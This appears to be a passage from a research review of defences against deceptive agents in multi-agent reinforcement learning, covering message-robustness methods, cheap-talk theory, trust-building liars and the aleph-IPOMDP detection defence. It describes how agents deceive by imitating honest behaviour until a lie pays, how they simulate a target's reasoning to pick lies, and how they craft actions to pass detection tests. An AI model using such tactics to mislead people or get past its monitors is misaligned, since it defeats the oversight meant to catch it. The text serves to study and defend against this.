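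Ma and colleagues also compared DMAC with the two earlier defences. The table gives win rates for T2MAC under an attacker that had learned to lower the victims' reward.

| Defence | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic junction | Predator–prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 37.9% |
| R-MACRL | 33.2% | 39.8% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| AME | 37.6% | 42.4% | 50.8% | 40.5% |
| DMAC | 60.4% | 62.7% | 70.4% | 66.3% |

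DMAC performs by far the best in every task, and it also has the highest win rates when there is no attack. In StarCraft, for example, it won 83.7% of unattacked games, compared with 81.2% for the original team. The ranking is the same for a second communication method and for random messages.

The researchers tested their own method and reported win rates without a measure of spread. The setting may also have put AME at a disadvantage. Both communication methods let agents choose whom to communicate with, so a receiver may hear from only a few teammates, and voting works poorly with few voters.

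AME's effect on performance when there is no attack also varies between papers. Ma and colleagues found a slight improvement, while the ADMAC experiments showed a large loss. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ in how much agents depend on one another's unique information, although the implementations may differ too.

DMAC reduces the effect of false messages without trying to identify them, much as Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi trained agents to depend less on messages in general. This could limit the damage from a self-interested sender, but Ma and colleagues tested DMAC only against cut links and altered messages.

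### Messages that survive damage

The format of a message also affects how easily an attacker can distort it. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced learned codes with a structured code based on *hyperdimensional computing*, which represents each concept as a long random list of numbers.

A simple version represents each concept as a list of +1s and −1s. To report a wall to the north and open floor to the east, the sender multiplies the list for "north" by the list for "wall", entry by entry. It does the same for "east" and "open", then adds the two results. The receiver multiplies the total by "north". Every entry of "north" squared is 1, so the first part turns back into "wall". The second part turns into a jumble that resembles nothing in the dictionary, and the receiver picks the known concept closest to the result. Song and colleagues' system, Herm,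 uses a different kind of multiplication but the same principle.

The code withstands damage because unrelated random lists are rarely alike. Two such lists of 128 entries typically have a similarity within about 0.09 of zero, where identical lists score 1. If noise flips a fifth of the entries in a list, its similarity to the original is still 0.6, so the receiver can easily recognise it.

Song and colleagues tested Herm with random noise and with changes designed to mislead. In Hallway, a small task where every message matters, Herm succeeded in all episodes without an attack and in at least 90% under every attack. A team using AME succeeded in only about 5% of episodes even without an attack. This fits the example of the lone witness, since voting discards information that only one agent has.

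In two StarCraft tasks, Herm was much less robust. In one, the strongest one-step attack cut Herm's win rate from 67.2% to 18.6% and AME's from 48.9% to 15.1%. Under one of the repeated attacks, AME won slightly more often than Herm (36.0% against 33.9%). A durable code therefore helps, but a strong attacker can still do serious harm.

A durable code doesn't protect against a lying sender, which can encode a false report as reliably as a true one. But Herm's messages could close the loophole in the action check that lets a liar send a true observation with a false code. If the receiver can decode the observation from the same message its policy uses, the liar can't send two different versions. Song and colleagues didn't test this, and their messages may lose some detail because the code rounds continuous values.

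### How much the choice of attack matters

Every result above depends on the attacks used to test the defence. *Finding the Weakest Link* studied an attacker that chooses which messages to alter, for which agents, and when. Choosing well made the attacks more effective in 15 of 30 scenarios, by an average of 42% in those 15. A defence tested only on randomly chosen targets may therefore look better than it is. No single attack was strongest in every scenario, so a good test needs several.

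Some teams did better under attack than without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the teams were less well trained than assumed. An attack that changes a poor decision may improve it, so a small loss under attack doesn't necessarily mean that the defence is strong.

The table compares these defences with the action check and Mitchell and colleagues' filter. Only the action check and the filter have been tested against a sender that learned to lie for its own reward. The other six defences have been tested against noise, cut links or an attacker that aimed only to make the team do worse.

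| Defence | What the receiver needs to observe | What the designers must train | Threat in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action check (Piazza and Behzadan) | Sender's raw observation, its move and its verified position | Nothing beyond the team's policy and critic | Self-interested agent that had never faced the check |
| Gaussian-process filter (Mitchell and colleagues) | Neighbours' messages and relative positions | A model of how neighbours' messages agree | Self-interested agent, with and without knowledge of the filter |
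| TrustCommNet (Parada and Angeloudis) | Message, sender's position and own observation | Message predictor, TrustNet and reconstructor, together with the policy | Limited changes to the messages of one to five cars |
| R-MACRL (*Mis-spoke or mis-lead*) | Messages only | Detector and reconstructor, with many attackers to train against | Learned changes to the messages of one or two agents |
| AME (*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning*) | Separate messages from several senders, most of them unaltered | A policy that can act on a few messages at a time | Any changes to one to three of the victim's messages |
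| ADMAC (*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*) | Messages, own observation and memory | A policy that separates each message's influence, and a reliability estimator | Noise and designed changes, each message having a fixed chance of being altered |
| DMAC (Ma and colleagues) | Nothing extra | An adversary that cuts links, then the communication policy again | Random messages and learned changes |
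| Herm (Song and colleagues) | Messages in the structured code | The policy and the network that combines messages, but not the code | Noise and designed changes |

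## Theory of when honest and dishonest senders look the same

A defence can identify false messages only if honest and dishonest senders differ in something the receiver can observe. A dishonest sender can remove that difference by behaving honestly until a lie is worth telling. Game theorists have studied how much a receiver can learn from such a sender, and their results show limits on what any check of behaviour can achieve.

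### What free messages can convey

A message is cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit anyone to an action. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, adds that the receiver can't verify it. A robot's radio report often meets this condition as well, because it describes a place the receiver can't see.

Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information, and that how much they carry depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. Suppose robot A knows how long a proper search of the east wing would take, and every duration from 0 to 100 minutes is equally likely. Robot B decides how long to search. B wants to spend the time the search needs, but A wants B to stay 10 minutes longer, to keep B out of rooms A wants for itself. Each robot's loss is the square of the difference between B's search time and the time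 that robot prefers.

A can't credibly report an exact figure. If B believed the figure, A would add 10 minutes to it. If B then subtracted 10, A would add 20, and so on. But A can credibly send one of two messages, "short" for anything under 30 minutes and "long" for anything over. B responds to "short" with 15 minutes and to "long" with 65, the averages of the two ranges. When the true duration is 30, A wants B to respond with 40, which is 25 minutes from both responses. Below 30, A prefers the response to "short", and above 30 it prefers the response to "long", so it has no reason to lie. B's root-mean-square error falls from 29 minutes without a message to 18 with one.

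If b is the difference between the two ideals, as a fraction of the full range, the number of messages that can carry different information is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A difference of 1 minute allows seven messages and a difference of 10 minutes allows two. At 25 minutes or more, the only stable outcome is *babbling*, in which A's message is unrelated to what A knows and B ignores it. Babbling is also stable when interests match perfectly. If B ignores every message, A has no reason to choose its messages carefully, and if A's messages are random, B is right to ignore them.

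In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that talk can be credible but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. In Farrell's earlier model, firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talking first helps them coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

So a partly selfish sender can still be worth listening to, as long as the receiver doesn't take its reports too literally. The consistency check gives B a reason to use or ignore A's message, but not to believe "long" while doubting "65 minutes".

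### Keeping a promise and meaning it

Farrell and Rabin also distinguish two properties of a message about what the sender will do. A message is *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender would want the receiver to believe it only when it was true.

Suppose robots A and B can either lift a heavy door together or search the open rooms separately. Each earns 10 if both lift and 6 if both search. If only one lifts, it earns nothing, and the one that searches earns 8 because it has the open rooms to itself. A announces that it will lift. If B believes this and lifts, A earns 10 by lifting and 8 by searching, so the message is self-committing, meaning A would keep its word.

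But suppose A expects B to search whatever A says, and so plans to search too. A would still like B to lift, because that would raise A's earnings from 6 to 8. A therefore makes the same announcement whatever it plans to do. The announcement isn't self-signalling, so B can't infer A's plan from it.

Piazza and Behzadan use these terms more loosely. They call a message "self-committing" based on what the sender did, not what it had reason to do. They call a message "self-revealing" if it tells the receiver which game the two are playing, including whether their interests conflict. The action check therefore wrongly infers cooperation from consistent behaviour when a self-interested sender also has a good reason, for now, to do what it said.

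### When observation teaches nothing

Bayes' rule makes the problem exact. In terms of odds, the receiver's belief after watching a sender is

odds that the sender is cooperative = prior odds × P(behaviour | cooperative) / P(behaviour | self-interested)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If a self-interested sender acts exactly as a cooperative one would, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. The receiver's odds then stay the same, however many moves it observes. A better algorithm can't help, because the observations don't distinguish the two kinds of sender. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

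*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives an example in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and its opponent doesn't know which. Strong defenders prefer to stand their ground and weak ones prefer to retreat. A defender earns 1 point for doing what it prefers and 2 points for avoiding an attack. The opponent wants to attack only weak defenders.

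If a weak defender retreats, it reveals that it is weak, the opponent attacks, and the defender earns 1 point. If it stands its ground as a strong defender would, the opponent holds back and the weak defender earns 2. Both types therefore stand their ground, and the opponent never attacks. Holding back is a mistake against the 10% of defenders that are weak, but attacking would be a mistake against the other 90%, so the opponent does best to hold back.

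Imperfect imitation still leaves some evidence, but possibly very little. The receiver in the earlier example expects cooperative agents to act consistently 95% of the time. If it knows that self-interested agents do so only 50% of the time, it needs about five moves on average to lower its trust in a self-interested agent from 0.9 to 0.1. If it knows that they do so 90% of the time, it needs more than 200.

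### Building up trust and spending it

A receiver that misjudges how liars behave is worse off than one that learns nothing, because a patient liar can raise the receiver's trust. Suppose the receiver starts with trust of 0.5 and expects self-interested agents to be careless, acting consistently only half the time. Each consistent move then multiplies the odds that the sender is honest by 1.9. The receiver acts on an important report only if its trust exceeds 0.95.

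The table shows what happens when a self-interested robot behaves perfectly for five moves. The last column is for a receiver that divides its initial suspicion differently. This receiver assigns a probability of 0.3 to a careless liar and 0.2 to an imitator, which behaves just like a cooperative agent until a lie is worth telling.

| Consistent moves so far | Trust when expecting only careless liars | Trust when also expecting imitators |
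|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

After five moves, the robot tells its lie and the first receiver acts on it. One step later, the receiver sees an inconsistent action and its trust falls to 0.71, but the harm has already happened. Four more consistent moves bring trust back above 0.95, and the robot can lie again. Each lie lowers trust by about as much as 3.6 consistent moves raise it, so the robot can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

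The second receiver knows that imitators exist, so its trust can't rise above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, however long it watches, and it never believes the lie. But it treats an honest robot in exactly the same way, so it also never acts on an honest robot's important reports, which are the most valuable messages.

The liar also has to decide whether the plan is worthwhile. Suppose that behaving cooperatively costs it c per step compared with what it would rather do, that it needs n steps to gain enough trust, and that the lie then brings it G (here the liar's gain, not the receiver's). The plan pays when

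nc < G

If a sender loses 2 rooms on each consistent step, five steps lose it 10 rooms, so a lie worth 30 rooms leaves a net gain of 20. If the receiver demanded 15 consistent steps, the net gain would be zero. If the lie works only with probability q, the sender gains on average only when nc < qG, where n is the number of steps, c is the loss per step and G is the value of a successful lie.

A behaviour check can therefore make deceit less rewarding, but it can't exclude a liar that accepts the loss. The size of that loss also depends on the task. In the coverage benchmark, both kinds of agent seek new cells, so an intruder can often look cooperative while giving up almost nothing. If c is zero, no period of good behaviour is long enough to deter it.

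When a liar has to imitate an honest sender for many steps, it may do a lot of useful work before it lies. If each honest step gains the team 4 rooms and the lie loses it 30, a liar that has to act honestly for eight steps leaves the team 2 rooms better off than if it had contributed nothing. A check could therefore be worth having even if it never identifies this liar.

A liar gives up less if it imitates honest agents only when someone could notice the difference. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* describes a player on the red team who can see a piece called the general. Some moves will give red away if the blue players know that red can see the general, but may look innocent if they don't. Red therefore needs to model what blue knows about it, and has to act like an honest player only when blue would otherwise identify it.

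### Honest senders that look dishonest

The receiver that expects cooperative agents to be consistent 95% of the time has a model that doesn't include honest agents who behave differently. If such an agent acts consistently 60% of the time, the receiver's trust in it falls from 0.5 to about 0.005 after six consistent moves and four inconsistent ones.

A longer record makes this mistake worse. With these figures, trust tends to fall towards 0 for any agent that acts consistently less than 78% of the time, and rise towards 1 for any agent above that rate. The receiver will eventually be almost certain that the honest agent at 60% is selfish and that a liar at 80% is cooperative.

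An honest agent can fall below the receiver's threshold for trust because it has a different policy or knows something the receiver doesn't. A robot with a slow camera can also fall below it, if it reports a clear corridor and then swerves around a box that has just come into view. A better-informed robot may be the most useful member of the team, but its extra knowledge makes it look dishonest.

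Ward and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. This excludes two of their examples of honest failure. In one, a submarine sends the correct location of a minefield, but noise changes the message. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99% of the time makes a wrong call in good faith. But a receiver sees only that the message was false, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

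A longer record can separate honest mistakes from lies if the mistakes are random. Suppose one umpire in 100 is corrupt and gets half of all calls wrong on purpose, while honest umpires get 1% of calls wrong at random. After one wrong call, an honest mistake is about twice as likely as corruption. After two wrong calls in a row, there is a 96% probability that the umpire is corrupt. This doesn't work for errors that repeat, because an honest umpire with a blind spot will also keep getting the same kind of call wrong.

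More sophisticated reasoning about other agents doesn't necessarily reduce these errors. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes a simulated buyer that knows the seller is trying to infer which item it prefers, and feigns interest in the other one. A seller that anticipates this learns to disregard the buyer's behaviour, so a sincere buyer can't convey its preference either. Alon also found that agents that reason too deeply about others see intentions in random or harmless behaviour.

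### A deceiver that simulates its target

The liar in the trust example followed a fixed plan, but a deceiver with theory of mind can choose what to say by predicting how its target will reason. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal model of such an agent. It defines deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, to achieve a further goal.

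Their main example is a car sale. The dealer believes the car is unsafe and wants the buyer to conclude that it should buy the car. The dealer also knows that the buyer will draw this conclusion if it believes the car is safe. When the buyer asks about safety, the dealer goes through four steps:

1. It picks a possible answer and assumes that the buyer believes it.
2. It adds this answer to what it thinks the buyer already believes, and works out what the buyer would conclude.
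3. If the conclusion is the one it wants, it estimates the chance that the answer will work.
4. It gives the answer if the estimate is high enough, and otherwise tells the truth.

The estimate is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

θ = α × β × γ

Here α is how much the buyer trusts the dealer, β is the dealer's skill at reading that trust, and γ is the dealer's confidence in its model of the buyer. A reckless dealer lies if θ is at least 0.25, and a cautious one lies only if θ is at least 0.75. In the example, α, β and γ are all 0.8, so θ is 0.51 and a reckless dealer lies. The buyer is sceptical, meaning it believes answers only when its trust is at least 0.75. Its trust is 0.8, so it believes the lie and decides to buy.

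A cautious dealer would have told the truth, because with β and γ at 0.8 its estimate cannot exceed 0.64, however much the buyer trusts the dealer. A deceiver's uncertainty about its target can therefore protect the target, which is a reason not to publish exactly how a defence works.

A trust-based defence tries to calculate α. A cautious deceiver that can predict α well also knows when to start lying. With β and γ both at 0.95, it would lie once trust reached 0.83. In the earlier table, the receiver that expects only careless liars reaches this level after three moves.

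### The truth can mislead a sceptic

In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, a dealer can sell an unsafe car by telling the truth. Suppose the buyer's trust is 0.4 and the other two numbers are still 0.8. The estimate θ is then about 0.26, so a cautious dealer admits that the car is unsafe. The sceptical buyer doesn't believe this, concludes that the car must be safe and decides to buy it, as the dealer originally wanted.

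Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. A deceiver could exploit that scepticism by telling the truth in order to be disbelieved, although this would require deeper reasoning than their agents have.

The result depends on the buyer believing the opposite of any answer it distrusts. Reversing a yes-or-no answer makes sense if the sender is wrong more than half the time, but the sceptical buyer does it whenever its trust is below 0.75. With trust of 0.7, it would reverse answers that it expects to be right 70% of the time. A receiver that ignored the dealer's answer would stay ignorant about the car's safety but wouldn't be misled. Piazza and Behzadan's check discards distrusted messages, so this danger doesn't apply to it.

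Sarkadi and colleagues worked through the possible combinations of cautious and reckless dealers with sceptical and credulous buyers, and implemented their model in Jason, a programming language for agents. They set the three numbers by hand and didn't model where those numbers come from. Only the dealer simulates the other side's reasoning, while the buyer uses fixed beliefs about the dealer. They left for future work a buyer that uses simulation to detect deception. Their model is therefore a good account of how theory of mind helps an attacker, but it doesn't test a theory-of-mind defence.

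### Piazza and colleagues on the limits of these defences

Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi addressed that question in a 2023 preprint, *Limitations of Theory of Mind Defenses against Deception in Multi-Agent Systems*. According to *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Sarkadi also worked on, the preprint found that the limits of a theory-of-mind defence depend on the setting in which agents communicate, and that deceivers thrive when they can exploit static play, learning biases and irrationality.

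The summary doesn't define these three weaknesses, but the trust example suggests how each could help a liar.

Static play could mean that the receiver follows the same rule throughout. A liar can then learn how many good moves it must make before the receiver will believe a lie, and make no more than that. If the receiver changed this threshold unpredictably, the liar would sometimes behave well for longer than necessary and sometimes lie too early to be believed, although honest senders would face the same uncertainty.

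A learning bias could be any systematic error in what the receiver has learned. For instance, a receiver that has met only careless liars gives too much credit for each consistent move.

Irrational behaviour by honest agents could make a liar harder to detect, even if those agents are all trying to help. If cooperative agents act inconsistently 20% of the time instead of 5%, an inconsistent move is much weaker evidence against anyone. If self-interested agents are still expected to be consistent half the time, the number of consistent moves needed to offset a lie falls from about 3.6 to about 2.

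Alon and colleagues also note that the preprint's model assumes a victim that can, within limits, use theory of mind to tell deceptive from honest behaviour. In their own work, they drop this assumption and study a deceiver that mentalises more deeply than its victim.

In a dissertation submitted in February 2026, Piazza argues that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents. Piazza aims to provide one for both learning and rule-based systems, using game theory, information theory and machine-learning security. Behzadan advised the dissertation, and Sarkadi was on the committee.

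The dissertation covers both intended deception and deception that emerges from misaligned objectives or an incomplete view of the situation. Ward and colleagues' definition would exclude an agent that misleads others unintentionally because its view is incomplete. The dissertation's broader definition is probably more useful to a designer, because a team needs protection from both kinds of deception. But the right response depends on the cause, since better sensors may fix an incomplete view but won't fix a conflict of interest.

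### Making lies more expensive

If watching a sender can't reveal its intentions, designers can still change what it gains by lying or give the receiver other evidence.

One option is to make the sender care about the future. Suppose a trusted sender earns v at every step, and each step counts for δ times as much as the one before. If a lie brings G once and ends all trust from the next step on, honesty pays when

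δv / (1 − δ) > G

With v = 3 rooms and δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 27 rooms, so a sender still gains by telling a lie worth 30. With δ = 0.95, future trust is worth 57 rooms, and the sender loses by telling the same lie. Future trust deters lying only if the receiver discovers the lie and remembers who told it. It also fails as a deterrent near a known end to the interaction, because a sender that will never meet the receiver again has no future trust to lose. The trust reset in Piazza and Behzadan's check creates such an ending in every episode.

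Permanent punishment also harms honest agents. If honest robots each have a 5% chance of an accidental mismatch at each step, and one mismatch permanently ends trust, 64% of them will have lost the receiver's trust by step 20. A receiver that forgives occasional mismatches avoids this, but it also lets dishonest agents lie occasionally.

A costly signal, by contrast, is an action that is worthwhile for an honest sender but not for a dishonest one. In Ward and colleagues' game, a weak defender that stands its ground loses 1 point and gains 2. If retreating were worth 3 points to a weak defender, it would retreat, and standing firm would then prove that a defender was strong. A robot team could use the same principle by asking a sender to act on its own report first. If robot A says that the east wing is empty and the west wing isn't, B can ask A to search the west wing while B checks the east.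 An honest A loses little by agreeing, but a lying A gives up the east-wing rooms it was trying to keep.

A receiver that can check a report against the world doesn't need to infer anything from the sender's conduct. *Signaling Games* (2007) treats such verifiable information separately from cheap talk. If every robot can attach a photograph that it can't fake, the receiver has reason to suspect a robot that sends a report without one. However, the receiver will then also suspect an honest robot whose camera is broken.

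The receiver doesn't have to verify everything. Suppose it checks a random share r of reports, and a liar it catches gains nothing and loses future trust worth P. Lying stops being profitable when

r > G / (G + P)

With G = 30 and P = 57, the receiver has to check about 35% of reports. If each check means driving to the east wing, that may be impractical, and checking only the highest-stakes reports would make sense. Random checks also can't expose an imitator before its first lie, because all its earlier reports are true.

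Research on people also favours checking content over watching for signs of dishonesty. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) reports a fairly strong consensus that methods based on cues such as facial expressions detect human lies only slightly better than chance. He gives more weight to theories that consider what someone said, the context, and what the listener already knew.

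Piazza and Behzadan recommend layers of defences, which help only if they fail in different ways. Suppose two checks each miss 30% of lies and wrongly reject 10% of honest reports. If their errors are independent and the receiver accepts only reports that pass both, it misses 9% of lies but rejects 19% of honest reports. If both checks use a shared policy to predict the sender's next move, a lie that fits the predicted move will pass both, so the second check adds almost nothing. Combining an action check with occasional verification is more promising, because verification can still catch a false report from a sender that has learned to match its moves to its words.

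## Repeated-game simulations with an opponent too complex to model

A receiver that can't work out how another agent is deceiving it may still notice that it is doing worse than it should. Alon and colleagues published a defence based on this idea in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2026. The players in their simulations make offers and moves rather than send reports, so the results apply to messages only indirectly. But the deceiver knows how the defence works and plans around it, unlike the intruder in Piazza and Behzadan's experiment.

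### Beliefs about beliefs

In an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), one agent holds a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it after every observation. Other agents appear only as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, made them part of the state. In their interactive POMDP, agent i holds probabilities over pairs

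(s, mⱼ)

where s is a physical state and mⱼ is a possible model of agent j. In a simple model, j might pick every action equally often. In a richer one, j has its own beliefs and preferences and acts rationally on them.

The example is a game with two doors. One door hides a tiger (−100 points) and the other a prize (+10). An agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger's growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. Two growls from the left make an agent 97% sure that the tiger is there, unless the other agent opened a door in between, because opening a door places the tiger at random again. Each agent therefore benefits from estimating how sure the other is and whether it is about to open a door.

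After each observation, agent i updates its beliefs in three steps:

1. It uses each model of j to predict what j did.
2. It works out how the world would have changed, and how well its own observation fits.
3. It works out what j would have observed, and updates the beliefs inside its model of j.

The last step repeats the calculation from j's side. If j also models i, that calculation contains another one, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this by fixing the number of levels. With M models at each level and l levels, an agent has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels need about 1,000. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level. Updating beliefs then takes less computation, but the agent still has to consider the same number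 of policies.

### Why a deeper opponent is out of reach

Alon and colleagues count depth of mentalising from −1:

- An agent of depth −1 reacts to events and has no model of the other player.
- An agent of depth 0 treats the other player as depth −1 and infers its preferences from its actions.
- An agent of depth 1 treats the other player as depth 0, and can predict how its own actions will change that player's beliefs.
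- An agent of depth 2 treats the other player as depth 1, so it can anticipate such manipulation.

To model a deeper opponent correctly, an agent would have to include the opponent's model of the agent, which contains all of the agent's reasoning about the opponent. The agent's model would therefore have to contain itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. Giving the agent another level of reasoning doesn't remove the limit, because an opponent can always reason one level deeper.

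An opponent too complex to model is not on the agent's list of possible types. Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the types on the list, so the agent can become almost certain of a type that fits the opponent's behaviour badly if the others fit worse.

The limit applies to exact models, so an agent could still hold a rough model of a deeper opponent, like the imitator in the earlier trust example. Alon and colleagues rule this out by assumption, and their responder has no concept of a deceptive proposer.

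### A proposer that poses as random

The main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a proposer receives 1 unit of money and offers the responder a share, in steps of 0.1. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The responder has depth 0 and knows of three simple types of proposer. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep at least a threshold amount, either 0.1 or 0.5. They open with an offer close to zero, raise it after a rejection and lower it after an acceptance. The responder can usually tell a threshold proposer from a random one by the first offer. It then rejects a threshold proposer's offers until they stop improving. Rejection doesn't improve a random proposer's offers, so the responder accepts whatever it gets.

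A proposer of depth 1 can simulate all of this. It opens with a relatively high offer, which a threshold proposer would hardly ever make, so the responder concludes that the proposer is random. The proposer then cuts its offers sharply, and the responder keeps accepting them.

The responder doesn't correct its mistake because a random proposer makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often. Such a proposer would offer 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 with probability (1/11)⁴, the same as any other sequence of four. In the simulations, the responder still considered "random" the most likely type after 12 rounds. On average, proposers with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the responder expected, and those with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more.

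This trick requires the responder to believe that random proposers exist. Alon and colleagues argue that deception would occur even without them, as long as the deceiver can pose as another type that the victim treats more favourably.

Their definition of deception also requires the deceiver to mentalise more deeply than its victim. The intruder in the coverage task wouldn't meet this requirement, because it found its lies by trial and error. The defence doesn't depend on the requirement, since it uses only the opponent's actions and the responder's reward.

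### Two tests that every type can fail

The defence is called ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph. The responder simulates 200 histories of the game for each type of proposer it knows and uses them for two tests.

The action test checks whether the real offers are typical of that type. The responder compresses each simulated history with gzip, a common file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive data more than varied data. It then compresses the real history. The type passes if

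q(δ) ≤ c ≤ q(1 − δ)

where c is the compression ratio of the real history and q(δ) is the value below which a share δ of the simulated ratios fall. With δ = 0.1, the real history has to be in the middle 80% of the simulated ones. With δ = 0.3, it has to be in the middle 40%. A long run of identical offers compresses too well to pass as random.

The reward test does the same with the responder's total reward, using the setting ω instead of δ. A responder that accepts everything earns an average of 6 units from 12 random offers, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If a deceiver offers it 0.4 once and 0.1 eleven times, it earns 1.5, about four standard deviations below that average.

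The reward test can detect this deceiver even though the Bayesian update can't. Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another, while the tests compare each type with the evidence, so every type can fail.

A type that fails either test stays excluded for the rest of the game. While at least one type remains, the responder plays as usual. If none remains, it stops relying on its model and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a *grim trigger*, meaning the responder rejects every offer from then on.

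The reward test also rejects a type if the responder earns too much, so an unusually generous proposer can trigger the defence. Alon and colleagues note that designers could make the test react only to low rewards, but they are wary of fully trusting a generous proposer, who could be preparing to betray the responder at the end.

### How the threat deters a deceiver

A responder that uses a grim trigger loses every later offer, so it would prefer never to use one. The threat works because a deeper proposer can simulate the responder, including the tests, and predict what will happen.

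Suppose a proposer has a threshold of 0.1 and values each accepted round at the amount it keeps minus 0.1. If it offers 0.1 every time and the responder starts rejecting in round 4, it gains 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If it offers 0.4 on average and the responder accepts all 12 offers, it gains 12 × 0.5 = 6. The proposer can work this out before its first offer. A shallower opponent that can't foresee the tests wouldn't be deterred, so the responder could only punish it afterwards, which would also lower the responder's own payoff.

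The same arithmetic explains why a greedier proposer is harder to keep in the game. To pass the reward test as a random proposer over 12 rounds, a deceiver has to offer an average of about 0.38 per round with ω = 0.1, and about 0.45 with ω = 0.3. This leaves a proposer with a threshold of 0.5 only 0.12 or 0.05 per round above that threshold. In the simulations, this proposer played along only when the settings were low.

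### What the defence gained and what it cost

With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the defence cut the ratio of the proposer's total reward to the responder's by more than 40%. The deceivers still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and make some higher ones, and they eventually set off the reward test. With δ raised to 0.3, the proposer with the lower threshold set off the defence after six rounds.

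A defence can narrow the gap between the players and still leave the responder worse off. Suppose the proposer earns 9.6 and the responder 2.4 without the defence, a ratio of 4. If the defence ends the game early and they earn 1.4 and 0.6 instead, the ratio falls by 42%, but the responder loses three-quarters of its income.

The responder's own reward is therefore a better measure. Alon and colleagues tested five values of δ and five of ω against each kind of proposer. The number of runs for each combination is 50 in their text but 20 in a figure caption. For games against deceivers, they compared the responder's reward with a "sucker payoff" of 0.1 per round, which is what the responder gets if it accepts minimal offers.

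| Proposer | Comparison reward per round | Responder's reward with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at mild settings, and far less at strict ones |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0.2 at the best settings |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when δ and ω were both 0.1 |

Most settings helped against the deceiver with the lower threshold, but some cut the responder's reward to less than half of what it earned without the defence. The paper describes the best setting as a small ω with tight limits on reward, but a small ω gives wide limits under the paper's algorithm. Anyone reproducing the result should check whether the program used a small ω or tight limits.

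From these figures, the defence seems to help the responder overall only if deceivers are common. It gains the responder at best about 0.1 per round against a deceiver and loses at least about 0.1 per round against a truly random proposer. If those were the only two kinds of partner, at least half would have to be deceivers for the responder to come out ahead. This estimate leaves out any benefit from discouraging deceivers from playing at all.

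The tests' design makes the responder prone to wrongly rejecting random proposers. With δ = 0.1, each test accepts only the middle 80% of truly random histories, so a random proposer has roughly a 20% chance of failing it. With δ = 0.3, the chance is about 60%. The responder repeats both tests every round and never readmits an excluded type, so the risk can only grow. In the simulations, the probability of wrongly rejecting a random proposer stayed below 50% at the mildest setting and came close to 100% at strict ones. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive.

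Overall, the reward test was more likely than the action test to fire first. The action test mattered more in early rounds and when the limits on reward were wide. It also caused more of the early false alarms, while the reward test caused more of the later ones.

Alon and colleagues relate the deceiver's response to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The deceiver uses its model of the responder to find offers that pass both tests. It never reveals its true type, and the defence even encourages it to learn a new way to deceive. But the offers that pass also earn it less. Mitchell and colleagues' message filter similarly limited an omniscient attacker, because the lies that got through did less damage.

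The simulations also give the responder advantages that a real agent wouldn't have. It knows the full list of simple types and exactly how randomly each one acts, so its model fails only when the opponent reasons more deeply than it can model. In practice, the designers could get the model wrong, and the defence would then punish an honest partner. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of fit, and letting the agent learn its settings. They accept that a deceiver that imitates a known type well enough would still escape detection.

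### A game of bluff

The defence was also tested in a zero-sum game that lasts 12 rounds. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random at the start and applies throughout. The row player may know which table it is, but the column player doesn't. Each number in the tables is the row player's gain and the column player's loss.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
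| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies. A simple row player that knows this chooses the top row, because its average payoff is 2 if the column player picks at random, compared with 0.67 for the bottom row. A column player of depth 0 sees the top row, infers table 1 and chooses the middle column, so neither player gains anything.

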